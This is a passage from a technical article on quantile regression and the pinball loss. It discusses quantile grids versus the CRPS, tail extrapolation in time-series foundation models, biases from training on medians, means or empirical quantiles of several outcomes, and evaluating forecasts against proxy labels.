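The weights $\alpha_k/2$ and $\tfrac12$ count the pinball loss at every level in the grid equally. The endpoints $l$ and $u$ are the quantiles at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$, and $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\mathrm{IS}_\alpha$ equals the sum of their two pinball losses. Take the earlier forecast of 70, 95 and 130 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with an outcome of 100. The interval from 70 to 130 has $\alpha = 0.2$ and a score of 60, and a tenth of that is 6, the sum of the pinball losses 3 and 3. Adding 2.5, half the median's error of 5, and dividing by 1.5 gives 5.67, twice the average pinball loss of 2.83. Bracher and colleagues note that any other non-negative weights also give a proper score, as the level-by-level argument implies.

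Equal weights approximate the CRPS well only if the levels are evenly spaced over the whole range. The Hub's 23 levels run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 added at the ends. Bracher and colleagues say this puts slightly more emphasis on the wide intervals than the CRPS does. For the perfect normal forecast, this extra emphasis lowers the score by 11 per cent. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), on AI systems that forecast events, uses seven levels, with two close together in each tail, and the distortion is larger.

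| Levels | Weights | Score of a perfect standard normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All levels (the CRPS itself) | equal | 0.564 |
| 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99 | equal | 0.570 |
| 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | equal | 0.617 |
| The Forecast Hub's 23 levels | equal | 0.503 |
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 | equal | 0.455 |
| 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | by spacing | 0.577 |

The last row is the training loss from *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of time-series foundation models. It weights each level by the length of the part of the unit interval that is closer to it than to any other level, which gives 0.175, 0.2, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.175. Five levels weighted this way come closer to the CRPS than 23 equally weighted ones. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) also weights its levels by spacing, because equal weights would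 overcount the regions where levels are dense.

All six rows have the same minimiser, the true quantiles at their levels, so any row can be used to compare models on that grid. But a "CRPS" of 0.617 in one paper and 0.503 in another may come from the same forecast.

### Beyond the outermost level

Users ask for the 1st and 99th percentiles regardless of which levels the model was trained on. The t0 report tested such requests on its smaller model, t0-alpha, which outputs quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The released software interpolates linearly between these outputs and returns the nearest one for requests below 0.1 or above 0.9. Meyer and colleagues ran the model on all 97 forecasting tasks in the GIFT-Eval benchmark and measured coverage, the share of outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile.

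Interpolation worked well inside the grid. Coverage over all forecast steps was within 0.011 of the nominal level at the six interpolated levels, no worse than at the five trained ones. Outside the grid, the requested 0.01-quantile covered 0.109 of outcomes and the requested 0.99-quantile covered 0.893. Outcomes fell below the first about one time in nine, and above the second about as often, instead of one time in a hundred.

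GIFT-Eval's score cannot reflect this failure because it uses only the nine deciles. Even the full CRPS would change little: for a normal outcome, replacing both tails with the outer deciles raises its expected value by about 0.005, or 0.9 per cent. The pinball loss at level 0.01 more than doubles, from 0.027 to 0.060, so a grid has to include the extreme levels for a score to show the failure.

Meyer and colleagues then attached exponential tails to the same five outputs, without retraining. The tail on each side passes through the two outermost outputs. Coverage at 0.01 and 0.99 improved to 0.016 and 0.984, and the normalised quantile loss fell from 0.110 to 0.064 at level 0.01 and from 0.164 to 0.088 at level 0.99. On a subset of twelve tasks, they compared t0-alpha with three other public models that handle extreme requests differently:

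| Model | Response to a request for level 0.01 or 0.99 | Coverage at 0.01 | Coverage at 0.99 | Coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | nearest trained level | 0.091 | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| TiRex | nearest trained level | 0.099 | 0.893 | 0.794 |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | extrapolation from two outputs | 0.008 | 0.976 | 0.798 |
| Toto (first version) | 256 samples from a fitted distribution | 0.013 | 0.976 | 0.783 |
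| Chronos-2 | trained output | 0.009 | 0.984 | 0.744 |

Amazon's Chronos-2 is trained on 21 quantile levels, including 0.01 and 0.99, and its extreme quantiles are well placed. But its 80 per cent interval is too narrow, and 15.8 per cent of outcomes fall below its 0.1-quantile. When a level is in the grid, the correct quantile minimises the expected loss at that level, though a trained model may still miss it.

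The exponential tail is an assumption, and the deciles cannot check it. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) uses a version that is easy to do by hand. Moving from level 0.8 to level 0.9 halves the probability above the quantile, and the rule adds the same distance for each further halving:

$$Q(u) = q_{0.9} + (q_{0.9} - q_{0.8})\,\log_2\!\frac{0.1}{1-u} \qquad \text{for } u > 0.9 .$$

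The 99th percentile is 3.3 halvings of the upper-tail probability beyond the 90th. Given the true deciles of a standard normal, the rule puts it at 2.74, while the true value is 2.33. For an outcome uniform between 0 and 100, the rule gives 123, which is impossible. For the heavy-tailed outcome with $P(Y > y) = 1/y$, it gives 27 instead of 100. On GIFT-Eval, the exponential tails of Meyer and colleagues were slightly too short. The same construction makes the tails too long for a normal outcome, so the real series had heavier tails than a normal distribution, relative to the model's inner quantiles.

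*TabICLv2* (2026), a foundation model for tables, also joins its predicted quantiles with straight lines and adds exponential tails, which its report recommends for distributions with tails like the Gaussian's. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, however, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) call extrapolation from the deciles to the 1st or 99th percentile unreliable without retraining.

One alternative is to estimate the tail from the outcomes themselves. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses ordinary quantile regression for a moderately high quantile, then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which outcomes exceed it. The distribution's scale and shape can both depend on $x$, and the shape determines how heavy the tail is. The pinball loss at level 0.9 discards this information because its gradient does not depend on the size of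 a miss. Another option is to drop the fixed grid. *Aurora-X* (2026) has an output layer that takes the level as part of the query, so a user can request a level such as 0.9731 directly. Its published examples draw levels between 0.02 and 0.98.

A broader study from November 2026 makes the good tail results look less secure. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models without fine-tuning on 55 GIFT-Eval dataset configurations. For four of the models it added the levels 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99 to the deciles, on the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. It measured coverage separately at each forecast step and averaged the absolute errors:

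| Model | Error at 0.01 | Error at 0.1 | Error at 0.5 | Error at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.066 |
| Sundial | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.118 | 0.128 |

The paper observes that the two better models' errors shrink towards the tails. But an error of 0.010 at level 0.01 is as large as the level itself, and a quantile so low that no outcome ever fell below it would have the same error. On a dataset with only 50 windows, even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of about 0.012 at this level by chance. These figures are therefore not enough to distinguish a good 1st percentile from a useless one, though they show that Chronos-T5 and Sundial are far off.

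The same study shows that pooled coverage can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Across all forecast steps, one Moirai model looked almost perfectly calibrated on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, with an average error of 0.008. Its coverage at particular hours was off by up to 38 percentage points, but these errors cancelled when pooled. The t0 coverage figures for the full benchmark are also pooled over forecast steps, so they may mask similar errors.

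Recalibration, which relabels a predicted quantile with the coverage it achieved on past data, has the same limit as training. In the study, fitting this correction to the deciles alone with isotonic regression (a step-like increasing fit) gave an average coverage error of 0.103 at level 0.01, worse than the 0.077 without correction. Fitting it to all thirteen levels reduced the error to 0.019. Platt scaling, which assumes a smooth curve on the log-odds scale and can therefore extrapolate beyond the deciles, reached 0.039 from the deciles alone.

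### Several dates

Most of these models forecast many future dates at once and add up the pinball losses over dates as well as levels. This sum also splits into separate terms, one for each level at each date. Even a model with a perfect output at every level and date has therefore learned only the separate, or *marginal*, distribution of each date, because no term in the loss depends on how values at different dates vary together.

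Suppose that tomorrow's and the following day's outcomes are both standard normal. If they are jointly normal with correlation $r$, their total is normal with mean 0 and variance $2 + 2r$. When $r = -1$, the two outcomes cancel and the total is always 0. When the days are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 1.41, and when $r = 1$, the outcomes are equal and it is 2. The standard deviation is between 0 and 2 for any joint distribution of the two outcomes, normal or not, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations.

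| Dependence between the two days | Standard deviation of the total | 0.9-quantile of the total | Chance that the total exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite ($r = -1$) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | 1.41 | 1.81 | 8% |
| Identical ($r = 1$) | 2 | 2.56 | 16% |

Every row has the same quantiles at every level on both days. The two daily 0.9-quantiles sum to 2.56, which is the 0.9-quantile of the total only in the last row. Someone who stocks a warehouse for the week by summing daily 0.9-quantiles therefore assumes that when demand is high on one day, it is high on all of them.

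Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove in general that infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals but imply different answers to questions about the whole path. Their example is a risk manager who wants the chance that losses over five days exceed 5 per cent. One can estimate this directly from sampled paths. With only quantiles, one must also assume a form of dependence, usually through a copula, a function that links marginal distributions into a joint one. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* does this for models that output deciles. It fills in each marginal with interpolation and the logarithmic tails described above. It then converts each series' past values to normal scores by rank and estimates the dependence between series from the correlation of those scores.

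The dependence between dates then comes from history and the tails come from a formula, and a score computed one date at a time tests neither. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend joint scores such as the energy score, a multivariate extension of the CRPS, when the whole path matters.

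## Pinball loss on a statistic of several outcomes

Up to this point the label has been an outcome, but the derivation of the minimiser never used that fact. It used only the distribution of the number that the forecast meets. Let $Z$ be any label at all, with distribution function $G(z \mid x)$ given the input. By the same argument as for a single outcome, the slope of the expected loss at a forecast $q$ is

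$$G(q \mid x) - \tau .$$

The minimiser is the $\tau$-quantile of $Z$ given $x$. More exactly, a number $a$ minimises the expected loss if and only if

$$P(Z < a \mid x) \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; P(Z \le a \mid x),$$

which also covers labels whose distribution has jumps or gaps. Zhu and colleagues state this as Proposition 3 of their analysis. It needs no assumption about where $Z$ comes from. Nor does it need a finite mean if, as before, one subtracts a reference loss. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) proves this with the loss of a forecast of zero as the reference.

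If the same label $Z$ is used at every level, minimizing the pinball loss averaged over a grid of levels gives the quantiles of $Z$ given $x$ at those levels. Refining the grid recovers the whole distribution of $Z$ given $x$ in the limit, which may differ from the distribution of the outcome $Y$ given $x$. The earlier results on grids and the CRPS hold with $Z$ in place of $Y$.

Averaged pinball losses recover a conditional distribution when each case has one observed outcome. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani et al., 2025) attaches $K$ quantile outputs to a language model and averages the pinball loss over them against a single number per text. If that number is an observed price, the outputs estimate the quantiles of the price, but if it is a median of several prices, the same code estimates the quantiles of the median.

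Researchers often use summaries of outcomes because the individual outcomes are unavailable. Iwasawa and Nakanishi (2026), in *Quantile-Only Regression*, study data where agencies or earlier papers release only group sizes and a few quantiles, for reasons such as privacy. One of their examples is the time English local authorities take to complete Children in Need assessments, where the number of assessments and the quartiles are public but the mean is not. A quantile grid trained on the published medians would forecast an authority's median duration, which gives little information about how long one child's assessment might take. Iwasawa and Nakanishi want group means, and they warn that using medians in the regression instead can miss the coefficients of interest, because the gap between mean and median may vary with the group's characteristics.

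### Nine outcomes, one median

The gap between the two distributions depends on how the outcomes of a case arise. Zhu and colleagues still assume independent draws from $F(y \mid x)$ and, for simplicity, give every case the same number $M$ of outcomes. For their large-$M$ results, they also assume that $F$ has a continuous, positive density around the quantile, and they exclude levels close to 0 and 1. As an example, let the outcome be standard normal and let $M = 9$. The true 0.9-quantile is 1.28.

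The median of nine outcomes is the fifth when they are in increasing order. It is at or below $y$ exactly when at least five of the nine outcomes are. Each outcome is at or below $y$ with probability $p = F(y)$, independently of the others, so the count is binomial and

$$P(\text{median} \le y) = \sum_{i=5}^{9} \binom{9}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{9-i}.$$

The output at level 0.9 converges to the $y$ where this sum equals 0.9, which happens at $p = 0.699$. That $y$ is the 0.699-quantile of the outcome, or 0.52 for a standard normal. By symmetry, the output at level 0.1 converges to −0.52. The nominal 80 per cent interval between them therefore contains an outcome with probability 0.699 − 0.301, or about 40 per cent.

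The normal distribution was used only in the last step, to convert 0.699 to 0.52. For any continuous distribution, the level $F(Y_{(k)})$ of the $k$-th smallest of $M$ independent outcomes follows the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $M-k+1$. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses this fact to calculate how much the coverage of a prediction interval varies when there are few calibration data. Here it means that using medians of nine outcomes as labels reduces the coverage of an 80 per cent interval to 40 per cent, whether the outcome is a price, a waiting time or a temperature. Training on log prices gives the same coverage because taking logs preserves order.

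The output at level 0.5 still goes to the true median for every continuous $F$, because the Beta distribution for the fifth of nine outcomes is symmetric around one half. The failure is therefore easy to miss if you check only the central forecast.

### The mean as label

The mean of nine independent standard normal outcomes is normal with standard deviation 1/3. Its 0.9-quantile is 1.28/3 = 0.43, which is the 0.665-quantile of a single outcome. The nominal 80 per cent interval for the mean therefore covers a single outcome with probability 33 per cent.

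Unlike the median, the mean has no distribution-free version of this result, and for skewed outcomes the interval is also in the wrong place. If the outcome is exponential with mean 1, its true quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. With the mean of nine outcomes as the label, the outputs go to 0.60, 0.96 and 1.44. These are the 45, 62 and 76 per cent points of the outcome, so even the supposed median is too high. This substitution would not change the target under squared error, because the average of nine outcomes has the same expected value as a single outcome.

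Validation on the same kind of label will not reveal the problem. In the normal example, the true 0.9 quantile, 1.28, has an expected pinball loss of 0.128 against mean labels, more than twice the 0.058 for a forecast of 0.43. Against single outcomes, the true quantile has the lower expected loss, 0.175 compared with 0.264.

### The empirical quantile as label

Using one statistic as the label at every level discards the spread within each case. Pinball-Q instead uses the empirical quantile at each level as that level's label, so its outputs are not the quantiles of any single label's distribution. The output at level 0.9 is the 0.9-quantile of the empirical 0.9-quantile, the output at 0.8 is the 0.8-quantile of the empirical 0.8-quantile, and so on.

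Under the strict definition of a quantile, without interpolation, the empirical 0.9-quantile of nine outcomes is the largest of them, because eight outcomes out of nine are only 89 per cent. The maximum is at or below $y$ when all nine outcomes are, so its distribution function is $F(y)^9$. Setting this to 0.9 gives

$$F(y) = 0.9^{1/9} = 0.988 ,$$

and for the standard normal $y = 2.27$. The output meant to be the 90 per cent point is the 98.8 per cent point. At level 0.1 the label is the minimum, the output goes to −2.27, and the nominal 80 per cent interval covers about 98 per cent.

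The recipe applies the level twice. The label is already a high value within its case, and the loss at level 0.9 then picks a high value among those high values. The outputs at all upper deciles, with the lower ones mirrored, are as follows:

| Level | True quantile | Label: median | Label: mean | Label: empirical quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
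| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 2.27 |
| Coverage of the nominal 80% interval | 80% | 40% | 33% | 98% |

In every column the outputs increase with the level and would plot as a perfectly plausible distribution.

### Choosing the level to undo the distortion

*One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) deliberately takes a quantile of quantiles. It considers data spread over many agents, each of which may send a central server just one number. Each agent sends an empirical quantile of its own prediction errors, and the server uses a quantile of those numbers to set the width of a prediction set that should contain the outcome with, say, 90 per cent probability. Using 0.9 at both stages would in general miss the target, so Humbert and colleagues compute the coverage for every pair of ranks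 and pick the pair whose coverage is closest to 90 per cent without falling below it.

The maximum is a special case. If each agent has nine errors and sends the largest, the server should take the quantile of the maxima at level $0.9^9 \approx 0.387$. With 100 agents, that is the 39th smallest maximum.

The same correction works in training. If the label is the largest of nine independent outcomes, the pinball loss at level 0.387 elicits the true 0.9-quantile of the outcome. For the median of nine, the right level is the probability that at least five of the nine outcomes fall at or below the 0.9-quantile, which is 0.9991. So the distribution of the median determines the distribution of the outcome, provided that $M$ is known and the outcomes are independent. But training on the median is a poor way to recover that distribution, because estimating a 0.9991-quantile takes thousands of cases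 with similar inputs. For the median of 99 outcomes, the required level differs from 1 by about $3 \times 10^{-24}$.

With finitely many cases, the level that a quantile of empirical quantiles reaches is random. *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (2024) shows that this level follows a known distribution, the Beta-Beta, for any continuous outcome distribution. The level varies less as the number of cases grows, but in the example above it settles at 98.8 per cent.

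### How the software defines a quantile

The figure of 2.27 depends on which definition of a sample quantile is used. Rob Hyndman and Yanan Fan listed nine in 1996, and software packages differ in which they use. SAS (2021) notes that the definitions give similar results for about 100 observations or more and differ most in small samples with wide gaps between neighbouring values. The choice therefore matters for training labels computed from a handful of outcomes.

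Most of the definitions place the quantile at a fractional position among the sorted values and interpolate. The documentation of NumPy, the numerical library for Python, gives the position for $n$ values and level $q$ as

$$q\,(n - \alpha - \beta + 1) + \alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method. The default, type 7, has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which gives the rank $1 + (M-1)\tau$ that Zhu and colleagues use. For nine outcomes at level 0.9 this is 8.2, so the label is 0.8 times the second-largest outcome plus 0.2 times the largest. Type 8 has $\alpha = \beta = 1/3$ and a position of 8.73. Hyndman and Fan recommended it, according to the documentation of the statistics language R by the R Project, although R's own default is type 7 too. SAS defaults to type 2, which here gives the maximum.

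| Definition | Label at level 0.9 for nine outcomes | Output for a standard normal outcome | Coverage of the nominal 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types 1 and 2 (type 2 is the SAS default) | the largest | 2.27 | 98% |
| Type 8 (recommended by Hyndman and Fan) | position 8.73 | 2.03 | 96% |
| Type 7 (default in R and NumPy) | position 8.2 | 1.65 | 90% |

Switching from one package's default definition to another's moves the output from the 98.8 to the 95 per cent point of the outcome, but every definition leaves it too high. Interpolated labels are not single outcomes, so the resulting level depends somewhat on the shape of $F$, whereas the 98.8 per cent for the maximum holds for any continuous distribution.

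The step-like definition makes the target jump as $M$ changes. With ten outcomes, nine of them are exactly 90 per cent, so the label becomes the second-largest outcome, and the output falls from 2.27 with nine outcomes to 1.60 with ten. Interpolation smooths these jumps. Under type 7, the output is about 1.60 with four outcomes per case, the smallest number that Zhu and colleagues accept, and 1.65 with nine. When $M$ varies between cases and cannot be inferred from the input, the label's distribution is a mixture over the values of $M$, and the output is a quantile of that mixture.

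### The bias for large M

For larger $M$ a single formula describes the bias of the empirical-quantile label under any of these definitions. Let $Q$ be the true $\tau$-quantile, and let $\hat F(Q)$ be the share of a case's $M$ outcomes that fall at or below it. The expected share is $\tau$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)/M}$, as for any binomial share. If the share happens to be a little below $\tau$, the empirical quantile has to lie a little above $Q$ to take in the missing outcomes. The density $f(Q)$ is the share gained per unit of distance, so the distance is the missing share divided by the density:

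$$\hat Q \approx Q + \frac{\tau - \hat F(Q)}{f(Q)} .$$

This is the Bahadur representation, after a 1966 paper by Raghu Raj Bahadur, and the error in it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{M}$. For large $M$ the binomial share is close to normal, so $\hat Q$ is approximately normal with mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)/M}\,/f(Q)$. The pinball loss at level $\tau$ elicits the $\tau$-quantile of this label, which is its mean plus $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the standard normal quantile. The output therefore goes to

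$$Q + \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{M}}\;\frac{1}{f(Q)} .$$

Zhu and colleagues derive this bias in their Proposition 4. It is positive at levels above 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative below, so the predicted distribution is too wide. Halving the bias takes four times as many outcomes per case.

At level 0.9 the standard normal has density 0.1755. For $M = 9$ the formula gives a bias of 1.28 × 0.1/0.1755 = 0.73 and an output of 2.01. The exact output for the largest-outcome label is 2.27, so the formula underestimates the bias by about a quarter. For type 7 the exact output is 1.65, so the formula overestimates the bias. Zhu and colleagues correctly observe that interpolation changes the label by an amount of order $1/M$, which does not affect the large-$M$ result. At $M = 9$, however, a change of that order is about as large as the bias.

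Under the inverse-distribution-function definition (type 1), the comparison runs like this:

| Outcomes per case | Exact output at level 0.9 | Output from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 3.47 |
| 9 | 2.27 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.97 |
| 99 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 999 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| True quantile | 1.28 | 1.28 |

With 99 outcomes, the formula is accurate to about 0.02, but the bias is still 0.24 and the nominal 80 per cent interval covers 87 per cent. With 999 outcomes, the interval still covers 82 per cent.

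The formula divides by the density, so the error is large where the distribution is sparse. The earlier prices are uniform between 0 and 100 dollars with probability 0.85 and uniform between 100 and 1,000 dollars otherwise. Their 0.9-quantile is 400 dollars, where the density is only 1/6,000 per dollar. With 99 prices per listing, the formula gives an output of about 632 dollars, and the exact calculation gives 617. The coverage error is the same as for the normal outcome, since both outputs are at the 93.6 per cent point of their distributions.

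### From one outcome to very many

When $M = 1$, the median, the mean and every empirical quantile of a case equal its single outcome. Using any of them as the label therefore gives ordinary quantile regression, with no bias. The formula gives 3.47 at $M = 1$ only because it applies a large-sample approximation to a sample of one.

With two outcomes per case, the median and the mean are both the average of the two. In the normal example this average has standard deviation 0.71, and the nominal 80 per cent interval covers only 64 per cent of outcomes. With 99 outcomes per case, training on the median puts the outputs at levels 0.1 and 0.9 at −0.16 and 0.16, and the interval covers 13 per cent.

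For finite $M$, training on the median label gives the quantiles of the sample median (Zhu and colleagues, Proposition 5). As $M$ grows, the sample median converges to the true median, so the outputs at all levels converge to it too (Proposition 6). The predicted distribution becomes a single point, and its distance from the truth does not vanish. Zhu and colleagues measure this distance as the average gap between the two quantile functions, which is 0.80 for a standard normal outcome. With the mean label, the outputs converge to the mean in the same way, if the outcome has one.

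With the empirical-quantile label, the bias is zero at $M = 1$ and largest at small $M$ above 1. It vanishes as $M$ grows, because each label converges to the quantile it estimates. In that limit a model can give the right output at every level, but at $M = 9$ its intervals were much too wide. Quantile matching keeps the labels but replaces the pinball loss with absolute or squared error. This removes the leading term of the bias, because the best prediction under those losses is the median or mean of each label's distribution.

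All these figures are for independent draws within each case. If the outcomes of a case resemble each other more than independent draws would, the statistics are less concentrated and the distortion is smaller for any given $M$. If all nine outcomes of a case are always equal, every statistic equals the outcome and there is no distortion. The theorem about the label's distribution holds in all of these situations, but that distribution must be recalculated for each one.

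A similar collapse appeared earlier in reinforcement learning. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) studied algorithms that learn the distribution of the return, the discounted sum of an agent's future rewards, by updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. They tried storing expectiles, which relate to squared error as quantiles relate to absolute error, and using the next state's expectiles in the loss as if they were sampled returns.

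Rowland and colleagues tested this on a chain of states that ends in a random reward whose distribution has two peaks. The naive algorithm learned the reward distribution accurately at the last state, but as the updates worked back along the chain, the variance of the learned distribution quickly shrank to zero. They call the mistake a "type error" because the algorithm passes statistics to a loss that is meant for outcomes. Their corrected algorithm first constructs a set of sample values whose expectiles match the stored ones, then computes the loss on those samples. With this change, the learned distribution stayed close to the true one along the whole chain.

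## Substitute labels: what the mean tolerates and a quantile does not

The average of nine outcomes is a bad label for the pinball loss, but it works perfectly well for squared error. People who learned regression with squared error often get used to accepting any unbiased stand-in for the outcome, such as an average of repeated measurements or a reading from a noisy instrument. For the mean, this habit is sound. Suppose the label $Z$ is *conditionally unbiased*, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$. Then

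$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z - q)^2 \mid x\big] = \big(q - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Z \mid x).$$

The forecast $q$ appears only in the first term, so the minimiser is the mean of the outcome, whatever the spread of $Z$.

The squared-error gradient, $2(q - z)$, is linear in the label $z$, so only the label's mean affects the average gradient. The pinball gradient depends only on which side of the forecast $q$ the label falls, so its average is correct only if labels fall at or below $q$ as often as outcomes do, which equal means don't guarantee.

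The mean is also linear in the distribution, but a quantile is not. Suppose half the flats in a town cost 100 dollars and the other half cost 200. The mean price in the town is 150, which is the average of the two groups' means. The 0.9-quantile in the town is 200, but the average of the two groups' 0.9-quantiles is 150.

### Four labels with the same mean

If a standard normal outcome is measured with independent normal error of mean 0 and variance 0.25, the label is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.25. Its 0.9-quantile is $1.28 \times \sqrt{1.25} = 1.43$, which is the outcome's 0.924-quantile. The table compares this label with three others that have the same mean.

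| Label | Squared-error target | Pinball target at level 0.9 | Coverage of the nominal 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome itself | 0 | 1.28 | 80% |
| Outcome plus noise of variance 0.25 | 0 | 1.43 | 85% |
| Mean of nine outcomes | 0 | 0.43 | 33% |
| The conditional mean | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An unbiased label can therefore make the predicted distribution too wide or too narrow. The median is unchanged in every row, but only because all the distributions here are symmetric. If the outcome is instead exponential with mean 1 and the noise is the same, the mean stays at 1 but the median rises from 0.69 to 0.79.

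In principle, one could correct for the noise by training at a different level, as with the maximum of nine outcomes. For the normal outcome, training at level 0.874 on the noisy labels gives 1.28. But while the corrected level for the maximum was the same for every continuous distribution, the corrected level for added noise depends on the shape of the outcome's distribution, which the model is supposed to learn.

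### Comparing forecasts through a proxy

Labels also matter after training, when someone has to decide which of two forecasts is better. The forecasting literature calls a substitute label a *proxy*. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, asked which losses allow a fair comparison through one. They call a loss $L$ *exactly robust* if, for any two forecasts $q_1$ and $q_2$ and any conditionally unbiased proxy $Z$,

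$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, q_1) - L(Y, q_2) \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Z, q_1) - L(Z, q_2) \mid x\big].$$

The losses themselves may differ between outcome and proxy, but the expected gap between the two forecasts may not.

Their main theorem starts from any loss that strictly elicits some property of the distribution, without assuming which property. The loss is exactly robust if and only if it is a *Bregman loss*, which has the form

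$$L(y, q) = \psi(y) - \psi(q) - \psi'(q)\,(y - q)$$

for a strictly convex function $\psi$, up to an added term that depends on $y$ alone. Choosing $\psi(y) = y^2$ gives squared error. Every Bregman loss elicits the mean, so only forecasts of the mean can pass the test. Hoga and Dimitriadis also considered a weaker requirement, that the proxy preserves the ranking of two forecasts but not necessarily the size of the gap. This turns out to admit exactly the same losses.

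In a Bregman loss, $y$ and $q$ interact only through the product $\psi'(q)\,y$. The difference in loss between two forecasts is therefore a straight line in $y$, and its expected value depends only on the mean of $y$. For the pinball loss with $q_1 < q_2$, the difference is constant for labels below both forecasts, rises between them and is constant again above both. Let $F$ and $G$ be the distribution functions of the outcome and the proxy given $x$. Integrating the slopes $F - \tau$ and $G - \tau$ from one forecast to the other shows that the expected gap changes by

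$$\int_{q_1}^{q_2} \big(G(t) - F(t)\big)\, dt$$

between the two ways of scoring. For this to be zero for every pair of forecasts, $G$ has to equal $F$ everywhere. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove this in an appendix for the whole family of losses that elicit a quantile, assuming continuous distributions on a bounded interval. No condition short of equal distributions, including unbiasedness, is enough for quantile forecasts in general.

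In the example with measurement error, forecasts of 1.28 and 1.43 for the 0.9-quantile have expected losses of 0.1755 and 0.1774 against the outcome. Against the noisy label, the losses are 0.1981 and 0.1962, so the wrong forecast, 1.43, has the lower loss. When the CRPS is computed against the proxy, a forecaster who issues the proxy's distribution also scores better than one who issues the outcome's.

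These gaps are small, but more data makes the problem worse. In one of Hoga and Dimitriadis's simulations, two forecasts had the same expected absolute error against the true outcome. Against a noisy proxy whose error had half the variance of the outcome, their expected absolute errors differed by 0.005. A standard test of equal accuracy then rejected equality too often, and more often as the sample grew from 5,000 to 20,000.

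A proxy doesn't affect the comparison of two forecasts if $F$ and $G$ agree on the interval between the forecasts, even if they differ elsewhere, because the integral covers only that interval. For example, measurement error confined to the right tail doesn't affect a comparison of two reasonable forecasts of the 0.05-quantile. Worse forecasts can be further apart, and then the distributions have to agree on a longer interval.

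### When only the best forecast matters

Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, point out that a much weaker condition is enough when there is no need to compare two wrong forecasts. If the proxy has the same conditional $\tau$-quantile as the outcome, the true quantile is still the unique minimiser, because the loss elicits the quantile of whatever label it receives.

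The ranking of wrong forecasts can still change. Suppose that a price is equally likely to be above or below 100 dollars. Below, it is uniform between 90 and 100, and above, it is uniform between 100 and 140. The label is also equally likely to be above or below 100, but is uniform between 60 and 100 or between 100 and 110. Both have median 100. The excess pinball loss at level 0.5 for two wrong forecasts is as follows:

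| Forecast of the median | Excess loss against the price | Excess loss against the label |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 108 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

Scoring against the price favours 108, while scoring against the label favours 95. With either target, a model that can represent any function of $x$ and has unlimited data will still end up at 100. The choice of label matters when a model is too restricted to produce that best forecast, or when someone is selecting between two imperfect models.

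Holzmann and Klar's condition must also hold separately at each level of a grid. A proxy with the same nine deciles as the outcome is good enough for training nine decile outputs. A proxy that matches the outcome's quantiles at every level has the same distribution as the outcome.

For the mean, a proxy can be a better label than the outcome. The variance of the squared-error difference between two forecasts is proportional to the variance of the label, so a less noisy unbiased label distinguishes them with fewer observations. Holzmann and Klar simulated daily asset returns from a GARCH(1,1) process, a standard model of changing volatility, and compared forecasts of the next day's variance, which equals the mean of the squared return when the mean return is zero. Over 1,000 forecasts scored on squared daily returns, the correct model did not significantly beat three simpler ones, with test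 statistics between 0.8 and 1.0. When they replaced each squared return with the sum of squared five-minute returns, which has the same conditional mean but much less noise, the statistics rose to between 3.5 and 4.0. The same replacement would be wrong for quantiles of the squared return, because a less noisy label has a narrower distribution.

### Revised GDP figures

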